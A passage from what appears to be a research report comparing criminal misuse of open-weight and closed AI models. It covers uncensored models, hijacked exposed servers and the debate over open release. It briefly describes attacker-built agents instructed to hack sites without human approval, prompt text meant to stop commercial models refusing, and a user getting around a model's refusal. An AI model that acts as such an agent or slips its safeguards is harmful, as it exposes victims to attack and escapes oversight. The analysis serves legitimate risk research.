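Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. By then, xAI had limited image requests on X to paying users, and days later it said it would stop Grok from depicting real people in revealing clothes. xAI could change the rules for every user at once, but it had made the tool available to millions of people on a social network and acted only after an international outcry.

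Offenders also combine tools. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported finding sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. One user had then used another company's AI tool to make a more extreme image from one of them. The foundation didn't say publicly what kind of model that tool used, so the second step is "unknown".

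### How many uncensored models are there, and who uses them?

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough count of uncensored text models. Hugging Face hosts too many models to test individually, so they used information about the models' origins. They collected 17,104 models whose names or descriptions suggested a connection with uncensored content, and mapped which models and training data each one came from. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored, and it flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 as uncensored.

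As a check, the team put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 flagged models and 22 others. The flagged models complied 69 percent of the time and the others 23 percent. Many "uncensored" models therefore still refuse a good number of harmful requests.

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models listed are compressed copies of other models, which take up less memory but add nothing new. The list also includes models that nobody altered. Its most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without safeguards for other developers to build on. Most of those downloads presumably had nothing to do with crime. Supply is clearly plentiful, but neither the number of models nor the number of downloads measures misuse.

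Lin and colleagues also looked for services built on these models, and found far fewer with a clear criminal purpose.

| Where they looked | Uses of uncensored models found | What they were for |
|---|---|---|
| Directories of AI websites | 52 web applications | 37 offered sexual role-play; 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 229 applications | 14 malicious by the study's definition: 11 for sexual role-play, 3 for sexual stories |
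| Three underground forums | 32 listings out of 16,106 | Mostly adverts for tools such as WormGPT; the rest told readers how to build their own |

The study's "malicious" category is broader than this report's definition of misuse because it includes sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot, which need not harm anyone. The forum listings are closer to crime, but they show what people sold and recommended, not how buyers used it. The study covers only models on Hugging Face, and private use doesn't appear in any of these sources.

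Muah.AI, one of the 52 web applications, offers sexual role-play in text and had more than 14,000 active users. Hacked data showed that some of them had written prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI has since banned such prompts and begun to remove them. The company had renamed two uncensored open-weight models, which hid their origin. Recorded Future suspects CopyCop of using one of them, a version of Llama 3. Customers on more expensive subscriptions could also choose GPT-4, so Muah.AI belongs under "both". It isn't clear which model answered the abusive prompts.

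### Other people's servers

Criminals can use a self-hosted model without owning a server, because many companies run open-weight models on machines they have accidentally left open to the internet. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, which doesn't require a password by default. Anyone who finds one can use its model for free. The owner could see and block the requests, but someone who left the server open probably isn't monitoring it.

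In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent built to exploit this. That summer, the agent's operators had sent their full instructions to a Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. They told the model to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The instructions came with about 74 tools.

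The decoy ran none of the instructions, so Symantec captured only a plan for an attack. This is still misuse, because the instructions make the purpose clear. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the operators were looking for both self-hosted models and gateways to companies' paid accounts. Part of their text was meant to stop commercial models from refusing. They apparently didn't mind whether the model was open-weight or closed, so the case goes under "unknown".

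On 12 June 2026, the security firm Sysdig observed a similar tool that did use an exposed Ollama server. It requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight, including a Llama model with its refusals removed, and three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama can't run. Clark infers that the operator wrote the tool to work with any provider and switched to the exposed server to avoid paying.

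The operator aimed this tool only at practice systems on private networks, some of them invented. Clark admits that the tool might have a legitimate use, although taking someone else's computing power is illegal either way. Without evidence that the operator meant to attack anyone, this case doesn't count as AI-enabled hacking. More seriously, Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports, based on the company's own decoys, that attackers used hijacked AI services to run hacking agents against other people's live systems. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, and its summary doesn't name the victims or the models.

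## Why do closed models dominate the reports, and what does that say about future attacks?

Closed models could dominate the published cases for three reasons, each of which leads to a different forecast. If developers simply catch more misuse of closed models, the reports are weak evidence of what attackers prefer. If attackers choose closed models because they are more capable, they should switch as open-weight models catch up. If they choose them because they are easier to use, only careful attackers will leave ChatGPT.

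### Easier to see

The developer of a closed model can count the users it catches misusing the model. Anthropic, for example, rated the hackers it caught and found that the share posing a medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 percent in under a year. Nobody can produce a similar figure for people who run Llama or Qwen on their own machines.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could distort the count.

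| Invented figures | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 90 | 10 |
| Share of cases that investigators catch | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| True number of cases | 180 | 200 |

In this example, closed models account for nine out of ten reports, although open-weight misuse is slightly more common. That result depends on the ratio between the two detection rates. If investigators caught one in ten open-weight cases, the true number of those cases would be 100, and closed-model misuse would be more common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct the real count this way.

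The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much investigators depend on the developer to identify the model. The company's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether it was closed or open-weight. They found out only because OpenAI (2026) came forward five days later. If the agent had run on a self-hosted model, no developer could have come forward, and the model might still be unknown.

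A partial check is to exclude cases that developers found in their own logs and look only at those uncovered by outsiders such as police, security firms, charities and journalists. Google counts as an outsider for PROMPTSTEAL because the spyware used another company's model.

| Heading | Cases found by outsiders | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | WormGPT, xzin0vich-WormGPT, PROMPTSTEAL, CopyCop, the Stable Diffusion forums, the Wisconsin prosecution | 6 |
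| Closed | Las Vegas, Politology, keanu-WormGPT, the Grok images | 4 |
| Both | Muah.AI | 1 |
| Unknown | Palm Springs, WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT, Symantec's decoy, Zenity's decoys | 5 |

The large majority for closed models disappears, as one would expect if visibility bias were strong. But there are only 16 cases, ranging from a single bombing to a forum with thousands of images, and moving one case from "open-weight" to "closed" would produce a tie.

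Outsiders also have blind spots. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed chat logs that the security firm Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers. The logs are valuable evidence because they didn't come from an AI developer. But the analysis covers only cloud-based AI, used through programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, so it doesn't show how many attackers also ran their own models.

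### More capable

Open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a general index score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

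The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated 4 to 7 months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown since.

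Attackers seem to value closed models, since they steal access to them, but the theft is only moderate evidence that they need what those models can do. One Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, which suggests that some criminals want the best model available. But a stolen key is also free to use, and the account is in someone else's name. Thieves also hijack servers running open-weight models.

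Most of the reported cases didn't require the strongest models. The "Date Bait" scammers needed fluent Indonesian, and PROMPTSTEAL needed routine Windows commands. Even the hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used less capable models than Fable and Mythos, though safeguards may partly explain this.

Open-weight models may already be good enough to repeat the most serious of the earlier attacks. In AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, after the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported that month. By this measure, since June 2026 anyone has been able to download a model at least roughly as good at hacking as the one those spies used. The simulated networks had no defenders, so this is weaker evidence about attacks on well-guarded targets.

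Capability therefore explains less of closed models' dominance in the reports than it might seem to. It matters most for a hacker who needs something only the newest closed models can do, and their lead over open-weight models currently lasts about half a year.

### Easier to use

Using a closed model takes only a browser and an account, and products such as Claude Code come with the tools to act on a computer. An offender who wants to host a large open-weight model has to find suitable hardware, install the model and often fix its mistakes. CopyCop's operators apparently hosted such a model and still published articles containing stray model output.

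Even sellers of criminal tools, who have good reason to avoid a developer's control, may find it easier to use closed models. Google found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose refusals the seller had bypassed. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, these included Gemini.

This convenience may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. Hosted open-weight models are already about as easy to use as closed ones, and often cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

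Visibility and ease of use fit the evidence better than capability does, but nobody can say how much each contributes. The first two also reinforce each other, since offenders who choose closed models because they are easy to use are also the ones a developer is most likely to catch.

### What happens after a refusal

If offenders switch models when one refuses, safeguards on closed models may only move the misuse out of sight. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi is the most suggestive case, because it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. But that doesn't show whether the operators switched to another model, or whether the refusal made the campaign less effective.

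A refusal doesn't always send people elsewhere. The user in Bangui, for instance, found a way around Claude's refusal and carried on with Claude.

The clearest example of substitution comes from defenders. When closed models refused to analyse the July intrusion, Hugging Face staff turned to GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. A skilled team can evidently replace a closed model quickly when an open-weight model can do the task. An attacker with the same skills could presumably do so too, but a lone fraudster might not be able to.

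People who gave up after a refusal are missing from all this evidence because they committed no crime to report. The published cases therefore overstate how often determined offenders get past a refusal.

### What does an open-weight model add?

Even a confirmed case of open-weight misuse doesn't show that the model made things worse, because the offender might have done the same damage without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of "marginal risk", the risk that open-weight models add to that from closed models and older technology. The test has six steps, applied here to PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian spyware that gets its commands from Qwen.

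1. **Identify the threat.** Hackers working for Russian military intelligence want to steal documents from Ukrainian computers.
2. **Estimate the risk without open-weight models.** It is already high, because state hackers wrote spyware long before language models existed.
3. **List the existing defences.** Antivirus software looks for known malware, and network monitoring can reveal files leaving a computer.
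4. **Find what the open-weight model adds.** It may help the spyware avoid detection, but a closed model could supply the same commands.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Hugging Face can cancel the access tokens that the spyware uses. It would lose that power if the hackers moved Qwen to their own server.
6. **State the assumptions.** This analysis assumes that the generated commands didn't help the spyware much in avoiding detection.

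The marginal risk in this case looks small, even though the misuse was real and the attacker dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, but open-weight image generators made such images much easier to produce for people without technical skill. Users could adapt the models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and get around any safeguards. A closed model's developer can block such images, but the Grok episode shows that developers don't always do so.

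The results of their test also change as models improve. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. This was research rather than misuse, but it is a good reason to repeat the analysis.

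### What would count as a serious attack?

The forecast depends on what "serious" means. It could mean an attack that kills at least ten people. It could also mean one that causes at least $100 million in damage, or shuts down hospitals or power for days. These thresholds are arbitrary, but the distinction between deaths and damage matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* likewise asked its panel separately about catastrophic deaths, smaller harm events and losses from cybercrime.

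| Serious by | Attacker | Likelier model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One person with a gun or a homemade bomb | Closed, through an ordinary account |
| Deaths | A skilled group preparing in secret for months | Self-hosted open-weight |
| Damage | An extortion gang that wants quick results | Closed, probably through stolen access |
| Damage | State hackers who need to stay hidden | Either, or both |

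These judgements rest on a small number of cases. The one in the first row is the most certain, because attacks with ordinary weapons require little skill and a lone attacker will probably use whatever chatbot is already on his phone, as the Las Vegas bomber did. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) covers hacking, biological and chemical attacks. The first attack could be of a kind that only one of these publications covers.

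A group working on a chemical or biological weapon has more reason to avoid a closed model, since months of suspicious questions would give the developer time to notice. But an open-weight model may not be able to help enough. AISI warns that its hacking results don't carry over to other abilities, so the fact that open-weight models are close behind closed ones in hacking isn't evidence that they are close behind in biology.

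Speed can matter more than secrecy for doing damage. An extortion gang reveals itself to its victims anyway, and being banned by the model's provider after the theft may do it little harm. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage, so even state hackers don't always self-host. Other state groups may have been more careful, which would also make them less likely to appear in reports.

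The word "enabled" needs a definition too. If it covers any use of AI, the first serious attack will probably involve a closed model, because so many people use them for everyday questions. If it covers only attacks that would have failed without AI, the answer depends more on what models can do and how quickly open-weight models catch up. The damage threshold is also hard to apply without knowing which tools the attackers used. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which would easily meet the threshold, but gives no evidence that the thieves used AI.

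### The dispute over open release

Critics of open release argue that it can't be undone, a point AISI makes about models with dangerous abilities. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that users have made hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss, even though OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety tests.

Critics also cite a 2026 test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. It found that about a third of the answers gave meaningful help. Two uncensored models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

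Defenders can reply that the test measured willingness to answer, not real attacks. A terrorist would still have to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out the plan. The safest models also included both the closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3. But each request was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more help than the models gave in the test.

Lambert, who defends open-weight models, argued in autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that made Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarming in April, and that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of newly disclosed software flaws in October, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was "nervous about it". His observation is reasonable evidence against immediate disaster but weaker evidence about lasting harm, because attackers need time to adopt a model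 and investigators need time to discover its use.

Defenders of open release point to the Hugging Face breach, in which an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped the victim respond when closed models wouldn't. No person intended the breach, so it isn't misuse of a closed model. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containment and reconstruction with open-weight models before the two companies were in contact. GLM-5.2's documented use was to analyse the logs, which doesn't show that it stopped the intruder by itself.

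Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes a reply from Papadatos, a critic of open release, who calls this overstated. He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Critics could also point out that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model after the breach, which nobody could have done with a model already available for download. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

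As a compromise, Özcan and colleagues propose stricter release conditions for more capable models, with some weights going only to verified users. Developers of closed models already restrict their strongest hacking models in a similar way. ORF Middle East, a think tank that favours building defences on open-weight models, objects that a few hundred approved organisations can't include everyone attackers will target next. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the breach.
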